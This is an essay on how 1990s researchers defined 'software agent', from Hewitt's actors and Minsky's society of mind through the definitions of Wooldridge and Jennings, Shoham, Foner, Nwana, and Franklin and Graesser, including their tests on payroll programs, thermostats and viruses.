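# Software agents in the 1990s: what the term meant, where it was overused, and what its critics said

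## Where did the idea of a software agent come from?

A software agent is loosely defined as a program that acts with some independence, often on someone's behalf. The name spread through computing in the 1990s. People gave it to programs that sorted one person's email, searched online databases, or moved from one computer to another while running, and to groups of programs that divided a job among themselves. Throughout the decade, people disputed whether these had enough in common to share a name. The word and most of the ideas behind it are older, and they came from people working on quite different problems.

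In ordinary English, an agent is either someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with that person's permission. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, traced the definitions then in circulation to one or both of these senses. They added that the second sense includes the first, since acting for someone requires acting, though people can also act without anyone's permission. Computing adopted both senses. Researchers who built groups of cooperating programs mostly meant things that act, while interface designers meant something closer to a representative, such as an estate agent. Nwana (1996), in *Software Agents*, a survey from the laboratories of the telephone company BT, gave the word's everyday use as one reason why nobody could define it precisely. Specialists can control how a technical term like "fuzzy logic" is used, but they have less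 control over a word already familiar from phrases like "travel agent".

In the literature on agents, a system's environment is the surroundings from which it takes input and which its actions change. A robot's environment may be a room. Franklin and Graesser's own software example was Sumpy, a program whose environment was the file system of a Unix computer. It moved through the files, compressing some and backing up others, and went to sleep when the machine was busy. On their account, a system is an agent only relative to an environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is no longer an agent when it is put in a dark room.

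### Actors and societies of programs

The research line starts with object-oriented programming, a way of organising programs that took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. An object combines data with the procedures that work on it, and a message is a request to an object to run one of those procedures. For example, a bank account object holds a balance, and the message "withdraw 20" causes it to check the balance and reduce it. The rest of the program never accesses the balance directly.

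Carl Hewitt and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took this idea to its limit. In *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973) proposed building everything in a computer out of one kind of object, the actor, which they described as "an active agent which plays a role on cue according to a script". Numbers, lists, functions and whole databases would all be actors, and the only thing that could happen was one actor sending a message to another. They suggested that students picture a society of "little men", each of whom can politely ask the others he knows to perform some task. Their design already included delegation, as one of its two basic principles was that "every actor should act for himself or delegate the responsibility" to an actor who will.

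Hewitt's *Viewing Control Structures as Patterns of Passing Messages* (1976) gave a fuller account, which appeared as a journal article the following year. An actor there has two aspects: the action it takes when a message arrives, and its acquaintances, the limited set of other actors to which it can send messages. Acquaintance need not be mutual, and the system has no overall state that every actor can consult. One of Hewitt's simple worked examples is the factorial, the product of all whole numbers from 1 up to a given number. An actor that receives the number 3 requests the factorial of 2, which leads to a request for the factorial of 1. The answer 1 comes back, then 2, then 6. Hewitt's point was that a repeated calculation, which programmers usually think of as a loop, is also a pattern of messages.

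Hewitt's larger aim was to add a different model of intelligence, a society of experts. Most research in the field, he wrote, implicitly aimed at a single artificial human. Experts have to communicate, so a programmer who models them must specify what they tell each other. They also demand reasons from each other, so they have to state their justifications. Many things can happen at once in a society, but the recorded reasoning of one person shows little of this. In the long run, Hewitt hoped for systems that behaved like a community of scientists, proposing and testing theories.

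Later writers treated these papers as the ancestor of the software agent, which is fair if the claim is kept modest. Nwana traced the concept to Hewitt's "concurrent" actors of 1977, which run at the same time. Running in parallel was a purpose of the model from 1973 on, but the 1976 text deals with processing one step at a time and leaves the rest to later papers. Nwana also attributes to Hewitt a definition of an actor as "a computational agent which has a mail address and a behaviour", citing page 131 of the 1977 article. That article covers pages 323 to 364, so the quotation probably comes from somewhere else. The 1973 paper already uses the phrase "active agent", so the link between "actor" and "agent" does not depend on this quotation.

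Hewitt's use of the word "intention" can also be mistaken for a claim about minds. *An Algebraic Theory of Actors* (2004) recalls that he first defined an actor as an autonomous agent with intentions. In the 1973 paper, an actor's intention is a check that the conditions for handling a message hold. Hewitt and his co-authors called it the actor's contract with the outside world, and a programmer today would recognise it as a form of error checking.

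Kafura and Briot (1998), in *Special Series on Actors and Agents*, compared agents with actors. When an actor receives a message, it can send other messages, create new actors, and set how it will handle the next message. Between messages it does nothing. An agent, by contrast, may have an agenda that it pursues over time, whether or not any messages arrive. Actors mostly exchange data, while messages between agents tend to include more, such as a label showing whether the sender is requesting or reporting something. Kafura and Briot admitted that the distinction is not sharp, because some researchers spoke of "reactive agents" that only respond to stimuli and are very similar to actors.

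During the 1980s, a field called distributed artificial intelligence took up the society of experts as a practical problem. Researchers studied how several programs, each with part of the knowledge or data, could solve a problem together. Nwana's list of the field's classic systems includes the contract net, in which a program announces a task, other programs bid on it, and the announcer awards it to the best bidder. The list also includes DVMT, a testbed in which each program received signals from one patch of ground and the group had to work out the paths of vehicles crossing the whole area. Researchers cared mostly about how to divide tasks, coordinate the group and resolve conflicts between programs, and the individual programs could be fairly simple.

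Mainstream artificial intelligence researchers gave little thought to building agents until the mid to late 1980s. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) found this surprising in *Intelligent agents*, the survey that most later definitions start from, because one could define the whole field as the attempt to build agents.

### Minsky's mindless agents

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence and also at MIT, used the same word for something else. In the *Prologue* to his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he sets out to show that a mind can consist of "many little parts, each mindless by itself", and he calls those parts agents. An agent might only detect an edge or close a hand. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* uses "agent" for a simple part and "agency" for any assembly of parts considered in terms of what it accomplishes as a unit. The review *Examining the Society of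 Mind* puts a Minsky agent on the scale of a subroutine, a short piece of a program that does one small job when another part needs it.

The idea of a software agent grew out of an engineering problem. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky recalls the 1960s project in which he and Seymour Papert tried to build robots with eyes and hands. Each researcher developed a method of recognising objects, such as finding their edges and piecing them together, and each method failed when edges were hidden or faint. The hard part was getting different methods to work together, and Minsky thought that two different AI programs still hardly ever could.

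Minsky's problem was close to Hewitt's, and both men used the metaphor of a society. But Minsky's agents do not carry out tasks for a user, and any intelligence belongs to the whole group of agents. By the late 1980s, the word "agent" in a paper on artificial intelligence could therefore mean either a capable expert or a component whose work was too simple to need any thought.

### The assistant

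The other line begins with a wish for help, though its earliest root is uncertain. In *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990), recorded for The Machine that Changed the World, Kay says that John McCarthy had seen the need in the late 1950s. Kay had led the group at Xerox's Palo Alto research centre that developed overlapping windows and icons. By his account, McCarthy expected networks to deliver knowledge the way utilities deliver power, and people would need "something like an intelligent agent" to use them. It would be expert at finding things and open to advice, and McCarthy called it the advice-taker. Kay was recalling this some thirty years later, when he was promoting agents himself, so the interview is better evidence of what he thought in 1990 than of what McCarthy meant.

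The evidence is firmer for Oliver Selfridge, another pioneer of artificial intelligence. In April 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, who both had a large part in planning the network that became the internet, published an article on computers as a means of communication. It described the OLIVER, an "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", named in honour of Selfridge, whom they credited with the concept. History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET* counts this among the clearest early descriptions of a computerised personal assistant. Nobody had built an OLIVER, but it was meant to live in the network, take notes on what its owner read and bought, learn who the owner's friends were, and deal with minor matters without being asked. "Vicarious" means done in place of another, so the OLIVER fits the sense of agent that involves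 permission.

Over the next two decades, people instead built direct manipulation interfaces, in which the user acts on visible objects and the computer does only what each action commands. When you drag a document onto a folder, the document moves into the folder and nothing else happens. Myers (1998) described the style as "now ubiquitous". Even its menus drew partly on the idea of objects and messages. Kay (1989) explained in *User Interface* that the user first selects an object, which then provides a list of what can be done with it.

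Yet in the same essay, Kay looked beyond the interface that had made his name. He wrote that people communicate with themselves, their tools, their colleagues and agents, and that personal computing had so far concentrated on the first two. By agents he meant computer processes that would serve "as guide, as coach, and as amanuensis" (a secretary who takes dictation). He admitted that managing things is less glamorous than wielding a sword, but he credited management with creating civilisation.

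Kay contrasted manipulating a tool with managing an agent. A recent blog essay, *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*, summarises his argument. Users want to know how efficiently they can manipulate a tool, but whether they can trust an agent. An agent must therefore be able to explain itself well enough to show that it is still working for its owner. Kay expected agents to spread quickly in work where mistakes are easy to undo, and slowly elsewhere.

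The user here is delegating, which means handing a task to another party who decides how to carry it out. If you ask an assistant to arrange a meeting for next week, the assistant picks the day, writes to the others and books the room, and you may not like the day. Pattie Maes of MIT's Media Lab, who built some of the best-known agents of the 1990s, said in 1995 remarks collected by Elon University that anyone who delegates, to a person or a program, will "give up some accuracy". She thought people had no other way to cope with their workload.

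Like Kay, Dix and Finlay (1989) saw a choice between two styles. Their conference poster from the University of York, *AMO*, contrasted the passive tools of direct manipulation with an "intelligent" interface that cooperates like a colleague. At MIT, Malone, Lai and colleagues were working on something more practical. Their patent, which goes back to an application of June 1989, covers a system in which users fill in templates to specify what a program should do with incoming items. It states that an agent "processes information automatically on behalf of the user". This description doesn't compare the agent to a coach or colleague, and an agent of this sort could be a set of rules that the user has written.

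### Four kinds of agent, and a word on the loose

By the early 1990s the two lines were merging, and four kinds of agent recur in nearly everything written afterwards. Wooldridge and Jennings opened their survey with invented scenes from the future that illustrate three of them. In one, a user logs in to find the day's email already sorted by importance. This is done by an interface agent, a program that watches one user, learns that user's habits and offers to take over tasks. In another, a program consults several databases and returns the cheapest ways to travel to a conference. It is an information agent, which finds, filters or combines online information. In the third, air-traffic control fails in the country of Ruritania, and the computers of neighbouring countries negotiate over which of them will track which flights. They form a multi-agent system, in which several agents coordinate,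 negotiate or compete to get work done.

A mobile agent moves between computers while it is running and takes its code and data with it. A traveller's pocket computer might send an agent to an airline's computer to compare fares there and return with the answer. The traveller does not have to stay connected while it works.

The kinds overlap because their names describe different features of a program: whom it serves, what it handles, whether it moves between computers, and whether it works with other agents. Wooldridge and Jennings's imaginary email assistant fits three of the four kinds, since it serves its owner, confers with other people's assistants, and fetches a technical report before its owner has asked for it.

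Before any of the four, computers already had daemons, background processes that wait for an event or a set time and then run without anyone at the keyboard. A mail daemon, for example, waits for a message and then puts it in the right mailbox. Hewitt and his colleagues had already listed "demons", a related and older idea in artificial intelligence, as special cases of actors. A daemon acts, often for somebody, so it could be called an agent in the ordinary English sense.

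In 1992 a British daily newspaper, which Wooldridge and Jennings quote, predicted that agent-based computing was "likely to be the next significant breakthrough in software development". A year later Leonard Foner, who was studying agents at the Media Lab, wrote that most products already sold as agents were barely autonomous, "unless a regularly-scheduled batch job counts". Nwana reprinted the passage.

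## How did researchers in the 1990s define an agent?

Most definitions from the 1990s treat one of four things as essential to an agent: acting in an environment, acting for someone, communicating, or having mental states. Wooldridge and Jennings combined several of these in their 1995 survey, which offered a weak and a strong notion of agency. They thought the weak notion fairly uncontroversial. The strong notion adds mental states and is more open to dispute.

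### The weak notion

Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system, usually software, with four properties: autonomy, social ability, reactivity and pro-activeness. *Software Agents* (Jennings and Wooldridge, 1996), an article for engineers in the *IEE Review*, illustrates all four with an example in which a user tells a program to get cinema tickets for a new film on Saturday and to book a meal nearby afterwards. No program of the time could do this.

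An autonomous program operates without direct intervention by people or other programs and has some control over its own actions and internal state. In this example, the user states the task once and the program works out the steps. Social ability means interacting with other agents, and possibly with people, through an agent communication language, a shared message format for queries, statements and requests. The user's program needs this ability to query the programs that represent the cinemas and restaurants.

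Reactivity means perceiving the environment and responding to changes in good time. If the preferred restaurant is full, the program tries another, and if none is suitable, it reconsiders the film. Pro-activeness means taking the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding to events. The program might look up the last train home without being asked.

Pro-activeness is the hardest of the four properties to define. The same article sorts agents into three classes. "Gopher" agents follow rules set in advance, such as telling the user when a share price moves 10% from its average. "Service performing" agents carry out a well-defined request, such as finding the cheapest flight to Paris. "Predictive" agents volunteer help, such as by mentioning cheap holidays in South Africa to someone who likes safaris. Jennings and Wooldridge wrote that all three classes share the four properties. But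 the share-price gopher seems to take no initiative, since somebody else chose both the condition and the response. Either pro-activeness requires very little, or the simplest class falls outside the definition.

Two years later, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) rearranged the list in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*. They defined an agent as a computer system situated in an environment and capable of flexible, autonomous action to meet its design objectives. "Flexible" covers reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability, and the definition no longer mentions a special language for the social part. Their example of a system that is not situated was MYCIN, a medical expert system (a program that reasons from a specialist's rules). MYCIN got its information from what a user typed, and it gave advice to people instead of acting on anything itself.

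Jennings and colleagues held that an agent needs all these properties, and that the combination separates agents from objects, expert systems and ordinary distributed programs. They also noted that some researchers used "autonomy" in a stronger sense, for systems that learn from experience. Researchers who agreed that agents are autonomous could therefore still disagree about which programs qualified.

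### The strong notion and programs with beliefs

Under the strong notion of agency, an agent meets the weak notion and is also described or designed in mental terms. Wooldridge and Jennings gave knowledge, belief, intention and obligation as typical examples, and mentioned that some researchers had included emotions. They divided mental states into information attitudes, such as belief and knowledge, and pro-attitudes, which guide action, such as desire, intention and commitment. An agent in the strong sense needs at least one information attitude and one pro-attitude.

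"Description or design" covers two different things. Anyone can describe an existing program as wanting something without changing the program. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this habit as the intentional stance. Designing a program that stores beliefs and acts on them is harder, partly because ordinary logic handles belief badly. In Wooldridge and Jennings's example, Janine believes that Cronos is the father of Zeus. Zeus and Jupiter are the same god, and ordinary logic lets you swap two names for the same thing, so it would follow that Janine believes Cronos is the father of Jupiter. But she may never have heard of Jupiter. Theorists therefore needed logics that block such swaps inside a statement about belief.

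Yoav Shoham of Stanford University provides the clearest example of design in mental terms. His *Agent-oriented programming* (1993) defined an agent as an entity whose state people view as made up of mental components such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. Shoham wrote that "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer", meaning that a component is an agent because somebody has chosen to analyse and control it in these terms.

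This could let programmers apply the label to anything, so Shoham set conditions on using it. A programmer who calls part of a machine a "belief" needs a precise theory of belief that roughly matches common sense. The programmer must also show that the part obeys the theory and that the theory is useful for analysing or designing the machine. Otherwise, the programmer might as well swap the labels "belief" and "commitment", or call the two parts F112 and F358.

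Agent-oriented programming is a restricted form of object-oriented programming in the spirit of Hewitt's actors. An object may hold any data and receive any message, but Shoham's agents hold only mental components, and each message has a type, such as informing, requesting, offering or declining. He took the types from speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that studies what people do by saying things.

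The mental components have exact definitions. Write OBL(a, b, φ) for an obligation of agent a to agent b to see that φ holds. A decision is then an obligation to oneself:

DEC(a, φ) = OBL(a, a, φ)

Only the agent to whom an obligation is owed can waive it. An agent therefore can't drop a promise to another agent, but it can change its own decisions, which are obligations to itself. Under a rule of good faith, an agent with an obligation to bring about φ believes that it can do so and that φ will come true. Every statement also has a time attached, because an agent may believe on Monday that something will be true on Friday.

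Shoham tried out the idea in a simple language called AGENT-0, in which beliefs, commitments and capabilities are entries in databases. At regular intervals, the agent reads its new messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and carries out any commitments that are due. The programmer supplies its initial beliefs, its capabilities, and rules for taking on new commitments.

His worked example is an airline's booking agent. When it confirms a reservation, it commits to issuing a boarding pass one hour before the flight. A passenger, Smith, asks about flights from San Francisco to New York on 18 April and requests a pass for the one at 8:30. The agent may accept only if it believes that seats remain and has not already promised Smith a pass for another flight at the same time. It makes no commitment for the 8:30, which Smith learns only by asking. Smith then requests the 10:00 flight. The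 agent commits to Smith to issue that pass, and to itself to lower the count of free seats by one. At 9:00 on 18 April, Smith reports being present and the agent issues the pass.

An AGENT-0 agent accepts anything another agent tells it and deletes any beliefs that contradict the new information. Shoham himself described it as "completely gullible". It has no desires and cannot plan. All of the booking agent's commitments begin with a passenger's request, so it shows little pro-activeness. Strictly, it would fail the strong notion, which includes the weak one, although Wooldridge and Jennings cite Shoham's work as a typical case of strong usage. Researchers used mental states as an alternative test of agency as well as an extra requirement.

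Researchers also disagreed about which mental states to include. Many used belief, desire and intention, where an intention is roughly a course of action the agent has settled on. Rao and Georgeff (1995), who worked on such systems, reported that decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needed all three, while sociologists and researchers in distributed artificial intelligence doubted that three were enough.

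### Acting, serving and communicating

Franklin and Graesser reprinted many of the rival definitions in 1996. The broadest came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which 200 colleges and universities were using in 1995. It defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. In software, sensors and effectors can be ordinary commands. A passage about "softbots", or software robots, that Wooldridge and Jennings quote treats the Unix command that lists files as a sensor and the one that compresses them as an effector. Russell and Norvig called the notion of an agent "a tool for analyzing systems" and did not intend it to divide the world into agents and everything else.

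Maes had a more demanding definition, in which an agent inhabits a complex, dynamic environment and senses and acts in it autonomously to achieve the goals or tasks it was designed for. The word "inhabit" fits her wider interests. Bryson recalls in *The Limits of Artificial Agency* (2026) that Maes argued early on for using "agent" for both animals and artificial creatures. Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford added reasoning to the definition, saying that an intelligent agent continuously perceives, acts, and reasons in order to interpret what it perceives and choose what to do.

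David Smith, Allen Cypher and Jim Spohrer of Apple defined an agent as "a persistent software entity dedicated to a specific purpose". Persistence distinguishes agents from subroutines, which stop once their job is done, and a specific purpose distinguishes them from large applications with many functions, such as word processors.

None of these definitions specifies whom the agent works for. Shoham remarked that artificial intelligence had all but lost the sense of "agent" as one who acts on someone's behalf, though industry still used it. An IBM white paper defined intelligent agents as software that carries out operations for a user or another program "with some degree of independence or autonomy", using some knowledge of the user's goals. Jennings and Wooldridge quoted two more definitions based on acting for someone. Peter Janca defined an agent as any software to which one can delegate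 tasks, and Ted Selker defined it as something that does a thing another person could do for you.

Other researchers defined agents mainly by how they communicate. Genesereth and Ketchpel (1994) described a growing demand for programs that exchange information and services to solve problems none could solve alone. They defined agents as programs that exchange messages with their peers in an expressive agent communication language. They said agents could otherwise be "as simple as subroutines", but expected most to be larger and to have some kind of persistent control. Michael Coen of MIT defined the agents in his SodaBot system as programs that hold dialogues and that negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information.

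Foner's *What's an Agent, Anyway?* (1993) had the longest list of requirements. It started with autonomy, without which a program is just a "glorified front-end", and the ability to learn and remember how a particular user likes things done. It also required a discourse, a two-way exchange in which user and agent make their intentions and abilities known and agree on something like a contract. This rules out a hammer, a car's automatic transmission, and a garbage collector (the part of a programming system that reclaims unused memory), even though the last two act on their own. Even a human travel agent only partly qualifies if every booking starts from scratch with a stranger.

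Delegating a task involves some risk, so the user has to weigh trust in the agent against the harm a mistake could do. Foner thought people could trust an agent a lot in a game but very little with the control rods of a nuclear reactor. He wanted agents to degrade gracefully, which means completing most of a task instead of none of it when they misunderstand a request or meet an unfamiliar situation. He considered a human manner neither necessary nor sufficient for a program to be an agent. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, did not qualify because it had no autonomy, could not adapt to its user and performed no useful task.

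Foner's model agent was Julia, a program that wandered through text-based online game worlds and chatted with the players. Julia spent most of its time mapping a maze so it could give players directions when asked. Foner had no doubt that it was an agent, but he admitted that its grasp of conversation was primitive. Most of the ways it adapted to individual players, such as avoiding those who had recently killed it in the game, didn't help them. If the best example meets two of the criteria this weakly, the criteria are better for measuring how good an agent is than for testing whether a program is one.

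The table sorts the definitions by what they make essential.

| Who gave the definition | What an agent must do or have | What is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Perceive an environment and act on it | Acting |
| Maes | Pursue goals autonomously in a complex, dynamic environment | Acting |
| Smith, Cypher and Spohrer | Persist over time and have a specific purpose | Acting |
| Hayes-Roth | Perceive, act and reason continuously | Acting |
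| IBM | Carry out operations for a user or program, with some independence | Acting for someone |
| Foner | Converse with its user, adapt, merit trust and fail gracefully | Acting for someone |
| Genesereth and Ketchpel | Exchange messages in an agent communication language | Communicating |
| Coen | Hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information | Communicating |
| Shoham | Have a state that people view as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments | Mental states |
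| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Be autonomous, social, reactive and pro-active | Acting and communicating |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, strong notion | Meet the weak notion and have a description or design in mental terms | Acting, communicating and mental states |

Some of these definitions barely overlap. A program that tidies one person's files for years and never contacts another program fits the Apple definition well but doesn't meet Coen's. A program that starts up, negotiates with another program over the price of a document and then shuts down fits Coen's definition but lacks the persistence that Apple's researchers required. Franklin and Graesser found that Coen's definition had almost nothing in common with seven others they had listed, though they added that a program cannot negotiate without sensing and acting. The definitions also contradict each other on subroutines,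 which Genesereth and Ketchpel allowed to count as agents and the Apple researchers introduced persistence to exclude.

Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came directly from the examples its author had in mind. This fits Genesereth and Ketchpel, who made communication the central requirement because they wanted separate programs to work together, and Foner, who had spent his time watching people talk to Julia. If Franklin and Graesser were right, the definitions described different research projects, and there was no reason to expect them to converge.

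### Nwana's seven types

Nwana put the chance of a consensus definition at "nil", the same as for artificial intelligence. He pointed out that "agent" was already an everyday word, and that people who worked on software used it as an umbrella term for very different kinds of research. Some of them invented more names, such as knowbots, softbots, taskbots and userbots, and he wondered whether these only added to the confusion. On a mailing list about software agents, some people proposed adding a financial or legal element to the definition, an idea that others ridiculed.

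When he had to define an agent, Nwana described it as software or hardware that can act "exactingly" to accomplish tasks for its user. He preferred to list the types of agent that existed, because he thought a general definition only started long philosophical arguments in which people could recast almost any old software as an agent.

Nwana's typology starts from three attributes that agents should ideally have: autonomy, learning and cooperation. Each overlap gives a type of agent. Collaborative agents emphasise autonomy and cooperation, interface agents emphasise autonomy and learning, and collaborative learning agents combine cooperation with learning. Smart agents would have all three. Nwana did not count programs outside the overlaps as agents. He therefore excluded most expert systems, which are largely autonomous but typically neither cooperate nor learn.

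He then classified agents in other ways. They can be mobile or stay on one computer. They can be deliberative, planning with an internal model of the world, or reactive, responding directly to the present situation without such a model. He also grouped them by major role, such as finding information on the internet. Nwana merged all the classifications into a list of seven types: collaborative, interface, mobile, information, reactive, hybrid and smart agents. A hybrid agent combines two or more approaches, such as planning and direct reaction. He left out collaborative learning agents because he knew of none that cooperated and learned without also being autonomous. He kept smart agents, although none existed yet, because researchers hoped to build them.

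Two reviewers of the paper objected to the list. One argued that it mixed agents defined by what they do (information, interface and collaborative agents) with agents defined by their underlying technology (mobile, reactive and hybrid agents), and wanted a classification with two dimensions. The other made a similar point but suggested a different scheme.

Nwana printed the objection and replied that only information agents are defined by what they do, while collaborative and interface agents are defined by what they are. He argued that reactive agents are more than a way of building agents, because the researchers behind them have their own theory of how intelligent behaviour arises. He agreed that an agent need not be mobile and that agents vary along many dimensions. But he had "deliberately traded in accuracy for clarity" by using a single list, which he considered easier to follow than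 the hierarchy he had tried in an earlier version.

The reviewers' argument was stronger than Nwana's. He conceded in his reply that the list flattens several independent questions into one, and this makes his own rules inconsistent. A reactive agent that neither learns nor cooperates is on his list of seven, but it falls outside the overlaps that were supposed to mark the boundary of agenthood. The list can't settle how the word "agent" should be used, but it is still a useful record of how people used it because, as the first reviewer accepted, most of the agents in the literature fit somewhere on it.

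### Did the field need a shared definition?

Carl Hewitt told a workshop on distributed artificial intelligence that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed his field in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrassed artificial intelligence. Wooldridge and Jennings, who reported the remark, thought disagreement over terminology hardly mattered if many people were building useful applications. But they also feared that without discussion "agent" would become a "noise" term, which people could misuse until it confused the researchers themselves. Jennings and colleagues made both points again in 1998, writing that artificial intelligence had made progress without an agreed definition of intelligence, but that the field's terms would lose all meaning if nobody spent time on them.

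Shoham wrote in 1993 that "agent" had become meaningless unless a writer said which notion of agenthood was intended. In *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming* (1997), he went further and said that the work varied so much in content, style and quality that "software agent" meant nothing in general. He responded by defining his own use of the term precisely and leaving other definitions alone. This is enough for a technical paper, where the definition appears close to the claims, but it is much less help to someone who sees the word in a product's name. Foner thought that the term's loose meaning had left it open to that use.

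Michael Luck of the University of Warwick defended the loose use of "agent" in *From Definition to Deployment* (1999). He argued that the images the word calls up had made agents popular, even with the public, and were a prime reason for the field's very rapid growth. Loose terms also let researchers with quite different interests share a vocabulary, attend the same conferences and borrow from each other, while a strict definition might have excluded some of them.

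Luck also thought the lack of a common understanding did harm. It made it harder for researchers to communicate, and it encouraged "vast overuse and abuse of the terminology" as well as systems that were called agents for no obvious reason. He said the disagreement was probably both a help and a hindrance. His evidence that it helped is fairly thin, since in the same article he also credits the field's growth to the World Wide Web and to better technology for connecting programs on different computers. Agents might have attracted as much work under a narrower definition, and Luck gives no way to tell. He favoured frameworks and taxonomies that would keep "agent" as a broad term and give each branch of the field a clear identity.

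## Can any definition tell an agent from an ordinary program?

Franklin and Graesser wrote their 1996 paper because colleagues kept telling them that autonomous agents, as they described them, sounded just like computer programs. They responded with a definition in the style of mathematics. They expected it to fail in borderline cases, since they thought only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, but they believed that it clearly separated agents from most programs.

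### Franklin and Graesser's conditions

Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is both in an environment and part of it. Such a system perceives its surroundings and acts on them to further an agenda of its own. It does so "over time", and its actions affect what it senses later.

Requiring an agent to be in an environment excludes very few programs by itself. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output, then every program has an environment, senses it and acts on it. Franklin and Graesser made this objection to Russell and Norvig's broad definition. They explained that, under their own definition, an agent should not need anyone else to supply its input or to interpret and use its output.

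"Over time" means that the system keeps going instead of stopping after one job. The agenda can come from evolution, as an animal's drives do, or from a designer, so a program does not have to invent its own goals. The definition has no separate condition of autonomy, because Franklin and Graesser thought that anything pursuing its own agenda selects its own actions. They tested this on an imaginary agent whose only drive is to do what George tells him. They judged him autonomous because his own drive leads him to consult George and then obey, but they put him on the "fuzzy boundary" of the notion and added that he seemed quite useless.

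The requirement that actions affect later sensing is a feedback condition: an action must affect something in the environment that the agent can later sense. A thermostat meets the condition because it senses the temperature of a room, which rises when it switches on the heating. A payroll program reads the hours that employees have worked, but printing their payslips does not change those hours, so it fails the condition. When Charles Petrie, a fellow panellist, asked for a version of the definition that people could apply in practice, Franklin and Graesser proposed describing each agent by its environment, senses, actions, drives and way of choosing what to do.

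### Seven hard cases

The table applies the conditions to seven cases. Franklin and Graesser judged five of these cases themselves, though they did not always give a detailed reason.

| Program or device | Is it an agent? | Reason | Where the verdict comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | No | It runs once and stops, and its output does not normally affect its later input | The authors, who gave both reasons |
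| The same program, started every month by a timer | No, unless it reads its own earlier results | The timer keeps the process going, but the payslips still do not affect later input | The conditions |
| Spell checker run on request | Typically no | It fails in the same ways as the payroll program | The authors |
| Spell checker that corrects as you type | It "might well be" | It keeps running, and its corrections change the text it goes on to read | The authors; the reason follows from the conditions |
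| Thermostat | Yes | It keeps running, and the heating it controls changes the temperature it measures | The authors; the reason follows from the conditions |
| Mail-notification daemon | Borderline | It keeps running, but its notice affects the mailbox only if the user responds | The conditions |
| Computer virus | Yes | It copies itself into files, which changes what it finds on its next search | The authors; the reason follows from the conditions |

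Franklin and Graesser also applied other people's definitions to the payroll program, which was hard to exclude. They were not sure that Maes's definition excluded it. They asked whether IBM's phrase "some degree of independence" would cover a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of each month, but they never applied their own definition to that version.

A timer removes one of Franklin and Graesser's two objections to calling a payroll program an agent. The program still stops between runs, but the program and the timer together never stop. The other objection holds only if the program's output never returns as input, and payroll programs commonly keep running totals of each person's pay and tax for the year. In March, such a program reads the totals it wrote in February. If the file of totals counts as part of the environment, the program's actions affect what it later senses.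 The program also has an agenda in the same sense as a thermostat, because a designer gave it one. Franklin and Graesser claimed that their conditions exclude most ordinary programs however far one stretches the idea of an environment, but a payroll program with a timer meets those conditions with only a small stretch.

Franklin and Graesser used two spell checkers to argue that a program's task does not make it an agent. Both do the same task and could use the same dictionary, but only one stays running and rereads text it has already changed.

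The Unix daemon biff watched for new email and alerted the user. Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2018), in their lecture slides *Intelligent Agents*, list it with the thermostat as a trivial agent because the decisions it makes are trivial. Whether it meets Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition is less clear, because its alert changes the mailbox only if the user responds by reading or deleting the message.

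Franklin and Graesser count viruses among the main classes of software agent. A virus is an agent in the sense of something that acts, but not in the sense of someone who acts for another with permission, at least as far as the infected computer's owner is concerned. Nor do all viruses clearly meet the condition of acting over time. Some stay in the computer's memory, but others run only when someone starts an infected program and are otherwise as inactive as the payroll program.

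In all seven cases somebody designed a purpose into the program or device, so the agenda condition never changes whether one counts as an agent. The time and feedback conditions, which concern how long a program runs and what it is connected to, determine nearly all the results. The definition therefore separates some programs from others, but a program can meet it without being able to do anything a person would want to delegate.

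Franklin and Graesser accepted that their class of agents was too large to be useful without subdivision. Their taxonomy, a tree like those biologists use, first separates biological, robotic and computational agents. Computational agents divide into software agents and artificial-life agents, which exist in simulated worlds. Software agents divide into task-specific agents (such as Sumpy, the program that tidied a file system), entertainment agents (such as Julia, the conversational program that Foner studied) and viruses.

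To divide agents further, they preferred the mathematicians' method of defining a broad class and then naming the members that have some further property. Mobile agents are one such subclass, and mobile agents that also plan are a narrower one. Most of the rival definitions then describe subclasses. Hayes-Roth's describes reasoning agents, and Coen's describes information agents that negotiate. This is a sensible way to end a quarrel between researchers, because each can keep a favourite property without denying the word to everyone else. It doesn't settle whether the payroll program is an agent, which depends on the conditions that define the broad class.

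### Describing a program as if it had a mind

Wooldridge and Jennings had already given up on defining agents by their actions. In an earlier survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, they considered defining an agent as something that acts without outside guidance to maximise some measure of performance, but a transistor, which is essentially an electronic switch, fits that description. They also found that nobody could say what counts as a single action. For example, what Gavrilo Princip did in 1914 can be described as pulling a trigger, firing a gun, killing Archduke Franz Ferdinand or perhaps starting a world war.

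Another possibility was to require agents to be "high-level", with explicit symbols and something like reasoning. This would exclude transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which had neither symbols nor reasoning of this kind yet performed tasks that Wooldridge and Jennings considered impressive by AI standards.

They turned instead to Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. The worry is that one can take this stance towards almost anything. Shoham gave the example of a light switch. One can coherently describe the switch as a cooperative agent that can transmit current at will and does so whenever it believes we want it to, which we tell it by flicking the switch. This description never gives a false prediction, yet most adults would find it absurd.

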